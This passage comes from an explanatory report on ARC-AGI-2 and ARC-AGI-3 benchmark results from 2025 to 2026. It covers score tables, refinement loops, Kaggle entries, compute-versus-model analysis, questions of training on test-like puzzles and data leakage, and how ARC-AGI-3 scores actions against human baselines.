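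| The ARChitects' 2024 Kaggle entry | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| o1-pro | about 50% | 1%, estimated | $200, estimated |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| GPT-4.5, an ordinary language model | 10.3% | 0% | $0.29 |

The released o3 did no better, scoring 3.0% at medium effort in May 2025, compared with 53% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise, since 5% is only six puzzles. For example, o3-mini at high effort scored 0.0% in the March table and 3.0% in the May one.

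On the benchmark's web page, *ARC-AGI-2*, ARC Prize claims of these results that "Log-linear scaling is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2." Greenblatt's search had scaled this way, with a steady gain for each tenfold increase in compute. Using ARC-AGI-1 puzzles carried over into the new set, ARC Prize had estimated that o3-preview at high compute might reach 15% to 20%, at thousands of dollars a puzzle.

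By that estimate, o3-preview's score would rise from 4% to between 15% and 20% with about 170 times the compute, a gain of five to seven points per tenfold increase. To reach the contest's target of 85% at that rate, it would have needed another nine to fourteen tenfold increases, or at least a billion times as much compute. The rate could have risen once the score was well above zero, because such curves are often steepest in the middle, but it would have had to rise enormously to make any difference. ARC Prize was therefore right that nobody could reach 85% by giving o3-preview a bigger budget.

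The page also states that matching human efficiency would take new test-time adaptation algorithms or novel AI systems. This claim is harder to check because the companies that later raised the score did not disclose enough about their models to show whether they count as novel.

### The record by date

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
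| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's refinement loop on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's system | 72.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

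ARC Prize tested o3, Opus 4.5, Poetiq's system and Opus 5 on the semi-private set. Vahdati and colleagues took the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Deep Think from ARC Prize's leaderboard. The 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's own table, so it deserves a little less weight.

The scores in the table passed the average person's score of 60% in February 2026, eleven months after the launch. Gemini 3 Deep Think then came within half a point of the contest's 85% mark at $13.62 a puzzle. That was less than ARC Prize had paid people, but several times what it thought they would need. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, scored above 90% at a negligible cost per puzzle.

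The latest scores are too close together to rank the models. On 120 puzzles, the difference between 92.5% and 95.0% is three puzzles, and the standard error of a 95% score is about two points. Effort settings also make little difference at this level. In ARC Prize's tests, Opus 5 scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum.

Some systems built around commercial models may have scored higher. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services, lists 95.1% for a system that the startup Imbue built on Gemini 3.1 and 97.9% for one from Confluence Lab. Its list does not make clear which puzzles Imbue and Confluence Lab used. If they used the public evaluation set, whose answers are online, the scores are not comparable with those in the table.

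### A missing ability or a longer chain of steps?

Vahdati and colleagues report that every kind of method scores two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They conclude that all current methods share a fundamental limit in combining rules. But the ratio varies between models. o3 at medium effort scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a factor of almost eighteen, while Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% and 68.8%.

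A simple calculation can account for much of this pattern without any missing ability. Suppose that an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle amounts to several ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a row, that the solver must get all of them right, and that its errors are independent. Then

> score on ARC-AGI-2 = (score on ARC-AGI-1)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of steps. o3's two scores imply that *n* is about 5.5. The same value gives these predictions for later models:

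| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Predicted ARC-AGI-2 | Actual ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 21% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 58% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 67% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 80% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 97.5% | 87% | 90.4% |

The fit is close for a formula with one adjustable number, though not for every system. The formula predicts 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which IntuitionLabs lists at 77.1%, and 22% for o3-preview at low compute, which ARC Prize put at 4%. o3's score of 3.0% is also too close to noise to estimate *n* precisely.

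The calculation shows that a solver that makes ordinary mistakes would be expected to fall from 53% to 3% on a longer task. It does not explain how models became more reliable, and it cannot rule out that some puzzles need a distinct ability, such as reading symbols. If most of the difficulty came from such mistakes, ARC-AGI-2 measured the same ability as ARC-AGI-1 on a stricter scale, and the collapse in March 2025 is weak evidence of a second conceptual gap.

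### How a refinement loop works

While the companies improved their models, contestants and startups built systems around them. The Poetiq system in the record table uses a refinement loop, as Greenblatt and Berman did in 2024. ARC Prize (2025), in its review of that year's contest, called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In such a loop, a language model proposes rules for a puzzle, the system tests them on the examples, and the model corrects the failures. This repeats until a rule reproduces every example or the budget runs out, and the system then applies the best rule to the new input. A rule can be written as a Python program, which a computer runs, or as English instructions, which a language model has to carry out.

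Refinement can remove errors, but only those that the examples reveal, as the two-by-two puzzle from the start of the benchmark's story shows. Suppose the first candidate rule is "fill the grid with the colour in the top-left cell". This works on the first example but fails on the other two, where that cell is empty. The model might then widen the rule to use the colour found anywhere in the left-hand column, which reproduces all three examples. The loop stops there, although the rule fails on the new input.

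Open entries in 2025 refined different things. Berman's new system evolved instructions in English, while Eric Pang's evolved Python programs and saved useful pieces in a library for later programs to reuse.

Other entries refined a neural network instead of a program. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only seven million parameters. It starts with a rough answer grid and a separate internal state. It updates the state several times, uses it to correct the answer, and repeats both steps up to 16 times. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

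CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It starts from random weights and looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a simple rule that explains the examples is more likely to be right. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card and scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The two networks show that fitting a system to each puzzle can solve some puzzles even with almost no prior knowledge, but neither scored well on ARC-AGI-2.

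*ARC Prize 2025* extends the term "refinement loop" further, to test-time training and to the chains of thought of commercial reasoning models, in which the model often generates an answer, detects an error and tries again. Nearly every successful method since 2024 fits this broad definition, so the label does not explain why scores rose when they did.

The same loop's gain from a better model is a better clue. Poetiq wrapped its loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised the score from 31% at $0.81 a puzzle to 54% at about $31. It gained 23 points for 38 times the cost, or about 14 points per tenfold increase in cost, compared with the five to seven implied by ARC Prize's estimate for o3-preview. Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 a puzzle. ARC Prize considered the finding important because it showed that loops could make the models of late 2025 markedly more reliable,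 provided the model already knows enough about the subject and something can check its answers.

Extra reasoning can also be wasteful. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

ARC Prize expected companies to move such loops into their own products. If they have, a score that appears to come from a single model may come partly from a loop that outsiders cannot see.

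### The Kaggle contests of 2025 and 2026

Kaggle programs again ran without internet access, and so without commercial models. In the 2025 contest each program had 12 hours on four graphics processors to solve 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize valued the computing at about $50, twice the 2024 budget. The contest drew 1,455 teams, and these were the leading scores on the private set:

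| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2 | The ARChitects | 16.53% |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% |
| 5 | G. Barbadillo | 6.53% |

NVARC consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA. They combined the ARChitects' 2024 method of test-time training with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model. Before the contest, they also trained their model on many artificial puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues put the number used by the contest's winners in the hundreds of thousands and see this as a sign that reasoning still depends on stored knowledge.

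The ARChitects replaced their earlier model, which wrote a grid one cell at a time, with one that fills in hidden cells across the whole grid and then revises its answer. They kept their method of scoring each candidate answer using several flipped and recoloured versions of the puzzle.

NVIDIA wrote that NVARC's four-billion-parameter model outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. It did outperform o3, but Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 scored higher in the same season, at 31% and 37.6%. NVARC's advantage was its cost of $0.20 per puzzle, a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's and less than a hundredth of that of Poetiq's system.

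Small systems have improved little since then. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles in a few hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, or 22% when eight models worked together. The formula for chained steps would predict about 22% for the single model. Large commercial models overcame the drop in scores between the two benchmarks by becoming nearly perfect on the easier one, which no small system has yet done.

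In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* described reaching 85% accuracy as mainly an engineering problem, and said that matching human efficiency needed new scientific ideas. Commercial models confirmed the first claim within seven months. If GPT-5.6 Sol's cost was as low as The Algorithmic Bridge described, the second claim now holds only for small, open systems, at least when efficiency is measured by price.

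The 2026 contest tests those systems again. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, this is the last year Kaggle will host an official ARC-AGI-2 contest, so the top entries will share $500,000 whatever they score. The first eligible entry to reach 85% on the private set will win another $200,000. Entrants must still publish their code to win a prize. Submissions close on 2 November 2026, and results are due on 4 December. An open entry at 85% would show that this level of ability no longer depends on a commercial model, and would let outsiders test which of the system's components mattered.

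### More compute per puzzle or better models?

Comparing systems at similar prices shows how much of the rise did not need a larger budget:

| Cost per puzzle | Earlier system | Later system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 to $0.25 | The ARChitects' 2024 entry, 3% | NVARC, November 2025, 24% | 21 points |
| $2.20 to $2.52 | o3 at medium effort, spring 2025, 3.0% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025, 37.6% | 35 points |
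| $27 to $31 | o3-preview, low compute, 4%, estimated | Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025, 54% | 50 points |

ARC Prize's launch table listed o3-preview at $200, and the $27 is the repriced figure. Within about a year, the newer system at each price scored at least eight times as high.

Tokens became cheaper during 2025, so a similar price does not guarantee similar compute. But if each tenfold increase in compute added five to seven points to a model like o3, a tenfold drop in token prices would explain at most seven of the 35 points between o3 and Opus 4.5. Most of that gain must have come from a better model.

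Google's models allow a rough division of a single rise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% in November 2025, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% three months later at 17 times the cost, a gain of about 54 points. If the updated Deep Think was Gemini 3.1 Pro in a more expensive configuration, as Mowshowitz reported, there are two ways to get from one score to the other:

- **Better model first.** Going from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro added about 46 points. The two cost almost the same on ARC-AGI-1, so their costs on ARC-AGI-2 were probably close as well. The heavier configuration then added seven or eight points.
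- **More compute first.** Poetiq's loop added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think then scored 31 points higher than Poetiq's system for less than half the price.

By this calculation, the better model accounts for 31 to 46 of the 54 points, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The split depends on which change is counted first, because extra compute helps most when a model already solves some puzzles but not reliably. It did little for o3-preview near 0%, a good deal for Gemini 3 Pro at 31%, and very little for Opus 5 near 90%. The calculation also relies on IntuitionLabs' second-hand figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

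Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $7.17 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and $13.62 on ARC-AGI-2, less than twice as much. These figures, reported by Vahdati and colleagues, do not support their argument that leading models narrowed the difference between the two benchmarks only through cost increases of several orders of magnitude.

Training compute may still have produced the better models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how much compute they used for training between these releases, or how much of it went to puzzles that resemble ARC's. ARC Prize saw signs in late 2025 that models had learned the puzzle format, so some of the improvement attributed here to better models may have come from training on similar puzzles.

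## How far models had been trained for the test (2025 and 2026)

Most of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores came from better models rather than larger budgets per puzzle, but a model can get better at these puzzles simply by practising on them. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it believes leading reasoning models benefited from this training shortcut on both grid benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. A score earned that way still reflects learning, but the learning took place before the test, from far more examples than a person ever sees, so the score is weaker evidence that the model can adapt to something new.

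### Leaked answers, practice and general skill

Training for the test can mean different things, and each has a different effect on what a high score is worth as evidence.

| What the training contains | Effect on the hidden-set score | Expected result on a new type of puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers: the hidden puzzles or their solutions | Rises without any gain in ability | No gain |
| Practice on similar puzzles, often in very large numbers | Rises through a real but narrow skill | Small gain |
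| Training in the general skill of finding rules and checking guesses, on many kinds of problem | Rises because the ability improved | Comparable gain |

To show how leaked answers affect scores on its third benchmark, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded. ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.

Practice is harder to judge. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could produce it in bulk:

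1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the benchmark.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A checker confirms which solutions are right.
4. The company trains the model on the reasoning that led to right solutions, and the cycle starts again.

ARC Prize says this can scale to millions of puzzles, enough that almost any hidden puzzle resembles one the model has already solved. For example, a solver that had practised on thousands of ARC-style puzzles would know that designers often spread a colour over a grid and hardly ever single out the left-hand column. It would use that experience to choose between the two rules in the two-by-two puzzle, and under Chollet's 2019 definition, relying on such experience counts against a system's intelligence.

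Practice seems to work well only for reasoning models. Training a leading language model on millions of artificial puzzles had raised its score only to about 10% by 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning, even though their training data very probably included the public puzzles. A model that had memorised the answers would not need to reason its way to them, so leaked answers are unlikely to be the main cause of the high scores. The poor results without reasoning also count against ARC Prize's suggestion that enough practice could remove the need for test-time adaptation, at least for the models of early 2026.

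### The puzzles OpenAI gave o3

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set (300 of 400 puzzles) and shared no further details. In its announcement, ARC Prize said it had not tested a version without this training. A few hundred puzzles can be enough to train a model to a high score. The ARChitects reached 71.6% on the public evaluation set with extra training data based only on the 400 public training puzzles.

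The closest thing to the missing test is the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI says this version had no direct training on ARC puzzles, and it scored about 15 points below the preview at low compute. Its smaller compute budget and tuning for chat probably explain part of that difference, so ARC training probably accounts for less than 15 points. The released o3 still scored 26 points higher than o1 at high effort, so ARC training seems to explain only a minor part of the jump from o1 to o3.

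This comparison relies on OpenAI's description of its own training. Both versions of o3 may also have had incidental exposure to the public puzzles, which the comparison cannot measure.

### Gemini 3 and the colour code

ARC's data files store each colour as a digit. ARC Prize tests models on grids of digits, with a prompt that mentions neither the benchmark nor the colours. Yet in late 2025, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

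*ARC Prize 2025* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It calls the result a new form of overfitting that depends on knowledge. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises training examples and fails on others, whereas here the model learns the whole domain so thoroughly that it also does better on hidden puzzles that closely resemble the public ones.

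The example shows that Gemini recognised the format, but not that Google deliberately trained the model on ARC-style puzzles, because the colour code has been public for years. It also does not show that recognising the format helped, since knowing that 3 stands for green does not reveal a puzzle's rule. ARC Prize says it cannot tell whether the exposure was intentional and is not sure how much it raised scores. It published only this example.

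GPT-5.2 lost 14 points when Mitchell's team replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, which gives a rough idea of how much practice contributed to its score. The loss could understate that contribution, because the model could still recognise the layout and the typical rules. It could also overstate it, because unusual symbols may be harder to read for reasons unrelated to ARC. GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its score after the change.

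### What small specialised networks show

The Tiny Recursive Model learned from ARC-style puzzles and has no general knowledge. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than o1 at high effort, though the two were tested on different puzzles. A system that can only solve such puzzles can therefore reach a score that in 2023 would have looked like a breakthrough in general ability.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined where the score comes from. They took the copy of the model that ARC Prize had used to verify its results, ran it on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

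| Procedure | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle, followed by a vote | 40.00% |
| The original puzzle only, with no vote | 29.25% |
| 1,000 copies and a vote, but a blank or random puzzle label | 0% |
| 1,000 copies and a vote, stopping after the first reasoning step | 38.25% |

Voting over transformed copies supplied more than a quarter of the score, adding about one point each time the number of copies doubled. This form of test-time compute takes little computation. The network needed 32 milliseconds per attempt, while a Llama model with eight billion parameters needed more than four seconds on the same hardware and solved only about 2% of the puzzles after simple training on the public training set.

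The zeros come from the way the network identifies puzzles. It receives a label with each puzzle, and training attaches a set of numbers to that label. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label retrieves a stored program for the puzzle, which the rest of the network runs. They point out that this is not a leak of answers in the usual sense, because the evaluation puzzles and the training puzzles share no labels. But a label is useful only if the network has already trained on the examples that go with it. The model apparently adapts to a new puzzle by further training, and cannot solve one that it first receives when asked for an answer.

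The repeated reasoning steps that give the model its name added only about two points after the first step. They may matter more during training, which the experiment did not fully test. The tested copy also used fewer steps than the strongest version in the original paper, so the findings may not apply to that version.

The same question arose earlier with the model's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which combines several modules that update at different speeds. ARC Prize published an analysis of it, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, on 15 August 2025. According to Roye-Azar and colleagues, follow-up work on the model suggests that much of its performance came from the transformed copies and from a training method that corrects the network's answer at every step. They add that the theoretical justification for some of its components may not hold in practice.

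CompressARC had no training before the test and solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Solving about a fifth of those puzzles therefore requires only computation on the examples and whatever knowledge the designers built into the network's structure.

On ARC-AGI-2, both networks scored in single digits, and NVARC reached only 24% despite much heavier training on artificial puzzles. If training for the test explains the commercial models' scores above 90%, the companies must have trained them very differently or started with much more capable models.

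### The Witness comparison

New puzzles of the same general kind are a better test of whether a gain is narrow. Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026. Anthropic has not explained the gain, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that the company developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained the model for that kind of game.

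The researcher Guanghan Ning had built a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, and *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its later form. In each game, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths count, and the player has to discover the rules by trying paths. The private test has 17 games with 20 levels each, and the main score covers the first five levels. A model that matches the human reference scores 100, and one that uses twice as many moves as the reference on a level gets a quarter of the credit for that level.

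Ning and colleagues also varied the harness, the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its moves. The size of Opus 5's lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, depends heavily on this choice:

| Conditions | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness, with the board drawn in text symbols | 22.8 | 30.6 | 1.3 |
| Full harness, with the board as a raw grid of 64 × 64 cells | 11.0 | 30.3 | 2.8 |
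| Minimal harness, similar to ARC-AGI-3's | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.4 |

On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored at least 3.9 times as much as Opus 4.8, which had scored no higher than the old record. In the first row, the gain on Witness looks small by comparison, which supports the suspicion that Anthropic trained for ARC-AGI-3. But in the last row, where the conditions are most similar, the ratio is almost as large. Much of the apparent difference between the two benchmarks therefore comes from the harness.

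Opus 5 did equally well with text symbols and raw grids, while Opus 4.8 lost half its score without the symbols. ARC-AGI-3 sends its games as raw grids of the same size. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on such games or improved the model's handling of large grids in general, and either would produce this pattern.

The evidence of a narrow gain is stronger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% when the model could carry its own notes forward, about twice Opus 5's score. On Witness, with a harness that also stores notes, Astra scored 27.6, slightly below Opus 5. But Astra finished 10 of Witness's 85 games and Opus 5 finished two, so Astra was ahead on the longer levels. The human baselines also differ, because ARC Prize tested members of the public, while Ning's team tested its own members, who did not know the rules but may have been more used to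 such puzzles.

The Decoder reported in July that Opus 5 had stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move, but that the game used common mechanics. Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8 on another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with the model having been trained on that genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one poor result could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects companies to train for the most prominent benchmark first and to cover a wider range as researchers add harder cases, as happened with coding tests.

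Ning and colleagues tested how far training on some games carries over to other tasks. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 22 other games. The model played each game eight times in each of 30 rounds, or 5,280 plays in all. Its score on the private games, whose rules did not appear in training, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. On four unrelated tests, which included breaking invented ciphers and choosing informative experiments, it gained 4.1 points on average, with a 95% range of 2.1 to 6.2. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not improve under the same training.

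So practice on one family of puzzles can teach a little general skill, and the two can't be sharply separated. But the gains were modest, and the trained model was still far behind Opus 5. Most of the researchers work at Fleet AI, which has an interest in showing that its training games are useful.

A further experiment tested finding a game's rules separately from following them. On the eight public games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 with no help, 63.6 with general advice, and 97.8 when the prompt stated the rules. It could carry out almost any plan once it knew the rules, so most of its remaining difficulty was in discovering them. ARC puzzles are meant to measure the ability to discover rules, and Opus 5 still had a lot of room to improve at this on unfamiliar games, whatever practice it had received.

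### Whether the hidden puzzles stay secret

ARC Prize measured the high scores on semi-private puzzles, which it has never published. This is a defence against the charge that models had seen the answers, but not against the charge that they had practised on similar puzzles, because a company can generate lookalikes from the public sets alone.

The defence also depends on companies not keeping the puzzles they receive. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, which means deleting the traffic after processing it. Outsiders cannot check that providers do this. ARC Prize also leaves web search off during tests so that models cannot leak puzzles to the internet. It still acknowledges the possibility of "limited leakage over time", and releases a new benchmark roughly every year partly for that reason.

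A dispute in 2026 showed that data-retention terms can change. In June, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under those terms, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In September, Anthropic introduced what it described as an equivalent to zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. ARC Prize's results list now includes a score for Fable 5, so the two organisations presumably agreed on terms. The episode suggests that ARC Prize enforces its rule, though it could do so only because Anthropic had announced the change. Keeping data for 30 days to detect misuse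 is also very different from training on it.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Models can learn the public answers online, so a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private puzzles have leaked too. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview scored seven points higher on the public set at low compute and four points higher at high compute. For Opus 5, the gap is about one point. This smaller gap is weak evidence of a leak, since the gap has to shrink as both scores approach 100%.

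In ARC Prize's task-by-task results for ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 solved 114 of the 120 public puzzles (95%) at maximum effort, compared with 90.4% on the semi-private set. If the semi-private answers had leaked into its training, we would expect the two scores to be closer. But the 4.6-point difference could be due to chance with sets of this size, so it is weak evidence against a leak. The comparison also can't detect practice on similar puzzles, which would raise both scores by about the same amount.

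Models with downloadable weights allow a cleaner check for leaks. ARC Prize could run one on its own computers and compare the model's scores on the semi-private set and the fully private set, which commercial companies have never received. A much higher semi-private score would point to a leak. But its policy is to test such models through a public provider if their developer offers no interface. The new puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues offer another check, since leaked answers cannot explain Qwen3.5-27B's score on them.

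### Practice by people and gains on other tests

Another defence is that people also improve with practice, and nobody calls them unintelligent for it. This is partly fair, and ARC Prize publishes its training puzzles so that anyone can learn the format. But the people who averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2 had no special training. A person might practise on a few hundred puzzles, while the generating loop can supply a model with millions. On Chollet's definition, that difference in quantity matters even if both kinds of practice are legitimate.

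Defenders can also point to gains on hard tests unrelated to coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* mentions that in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem from the ICPC, a university programming contest. Training on ARC puzzles is very unlikely to have produced these results, so they are good evidence that reasoning models improved broadly. That makes it more plausible that much of the rise on ARC was real.

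Success on one hard test does not guarantee success on another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, yet scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI attributes much of the low score to the harness. ARC Prize argues that reasoning models do well wherever their training covered the domain and a computer can check the answers, which might explain why strength in mathematics does not carry over. Mathematics, programming and grid puzzles all meet both conditions, so companies could have trained models for each one separately.

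ARC Prize contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is not bound to domain knowledge. That overstates the difference, since people also reason better about subjects they know, but ARC Prize's practical conclusion does not depend on the contrast. If practice on public puzzles can raise scores on similar hidden ones, the hidden ones need to be of a different kind. ARC Prize followed this principle in ARC-AGI-3, publishing only 25 games and building the 110 hidden ones to differ from them.

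## ARC-AGI-3: interactive games and the role of memory (March to December 2026)

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, replacing the grid puzzles with small video games. The best model at launch scored 0.37%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the software ARC Prize uses to test every model, and 99.9% with software that kept its earlier reasoning available throughout a game. Both scores came from the same model, so they allow an unusually direct comparison between more reasoning and more memory.

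### How the games work

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On every turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks a cell or undoes the last move, and the game returns the changed grid, sometimes with a short animation. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player has to learn what the controls do by trying them, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. In a grid puzzle, by contrast, the solver has all the evidence at the start and knows what to produce.

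The games have four-character codes for names, because a descriptive name might give away the goal. In cd82, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, one control rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the goal is to reproduce a picture shown in the top-left corner, and that this requires lining up the container before dipping it.

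A game has at least six levels, and a player must finish one to reach the next. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it (one try in 355 for the game ls20). Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* states that a random player should solve any level after the tutorial no more than once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize also checked that its games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions joined together.

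ARC Prize published 25 games and kept two hidden sets of 55 each, a semi-private one for commercial models and a private one for the contest. It made the public games easier on purpose, so scores on them are higher than on the hidden sets.

### Counting actions, not thinking

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline:

> level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum

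A model that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. On the official leaderboard, the second model would get nothing, because ARC Prize limits costs by stopping a model when it has used about five times as many actions as a person needs. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about 4%.

The levels then count in proportion to their number. In a six-level game, level 1 is worth 1/21 of the total and level 6 is worth 6/21, so the last two levels make up more than half. Suppose a model matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 3. Its score for the game is

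> (1 × 100% + 2 × 25%) ÷ 21 ≈ 7%

The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level counts too. A model can reason for any length of time between moves and run code without adding to its action count. ARC Prize chose this measure because it penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison with people. Chollet likewise left computing power out of his 2019 definition of intelligence. The leaderboard shows the cost of the reasoning separately, on its other axis.

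### The human baseline before and after April

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among the roughly ten people who tried the game. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed it to the median result among players who completed the level. When an even number of players finish, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results, so with four finishers the baseline is the third-best result.

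Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions. The baseline would be 15 under the old rule and 20 under the new one. A model that takes 30 actions would score 25% with the old baseline and 44% with the new one.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the scoring change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, so a tight baseline rewarded luck. Also, because no level could score above 100%, players who beat the baseline easily on most levels still lost points for a single poor one. ARC Prize therefore raised the maximum to 115%, which a player earns by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. It estimated that the changes together changed scores by about half a percentage point for people and models alike, which was large relative to model scores at the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus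 4.6 went from 0.25% to 0.50%, the highest of the rescored launch results.

ARC Prize's statement that humans score 100% means only that at least two people finished every game it kept. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public and kept 135 across the three sets. In the results it published for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The Algorithmic Bridge's claim that people reliably score above 90% does not fit these records.

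The forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had picked its measure to get the result it wanted. This is a fair complaint about the 100%, but the scoring rule cannot account for the models' low scores. Squaring can shrink a completed level's score at most fivefold, because of the cut-off at five times the human count. Without squaring, the best launch score of 0.37% would have been no higher than about 1.9%. Full credit for every completed level, regardless of speed, would have raised it to at most about 9%.

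### From 0.37% to 62.7% in five months

These are ARC Prize's scores on the semi-private games. All models used a similar minimal interface, and every row after the first uses the rescored baseline.

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
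| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% |

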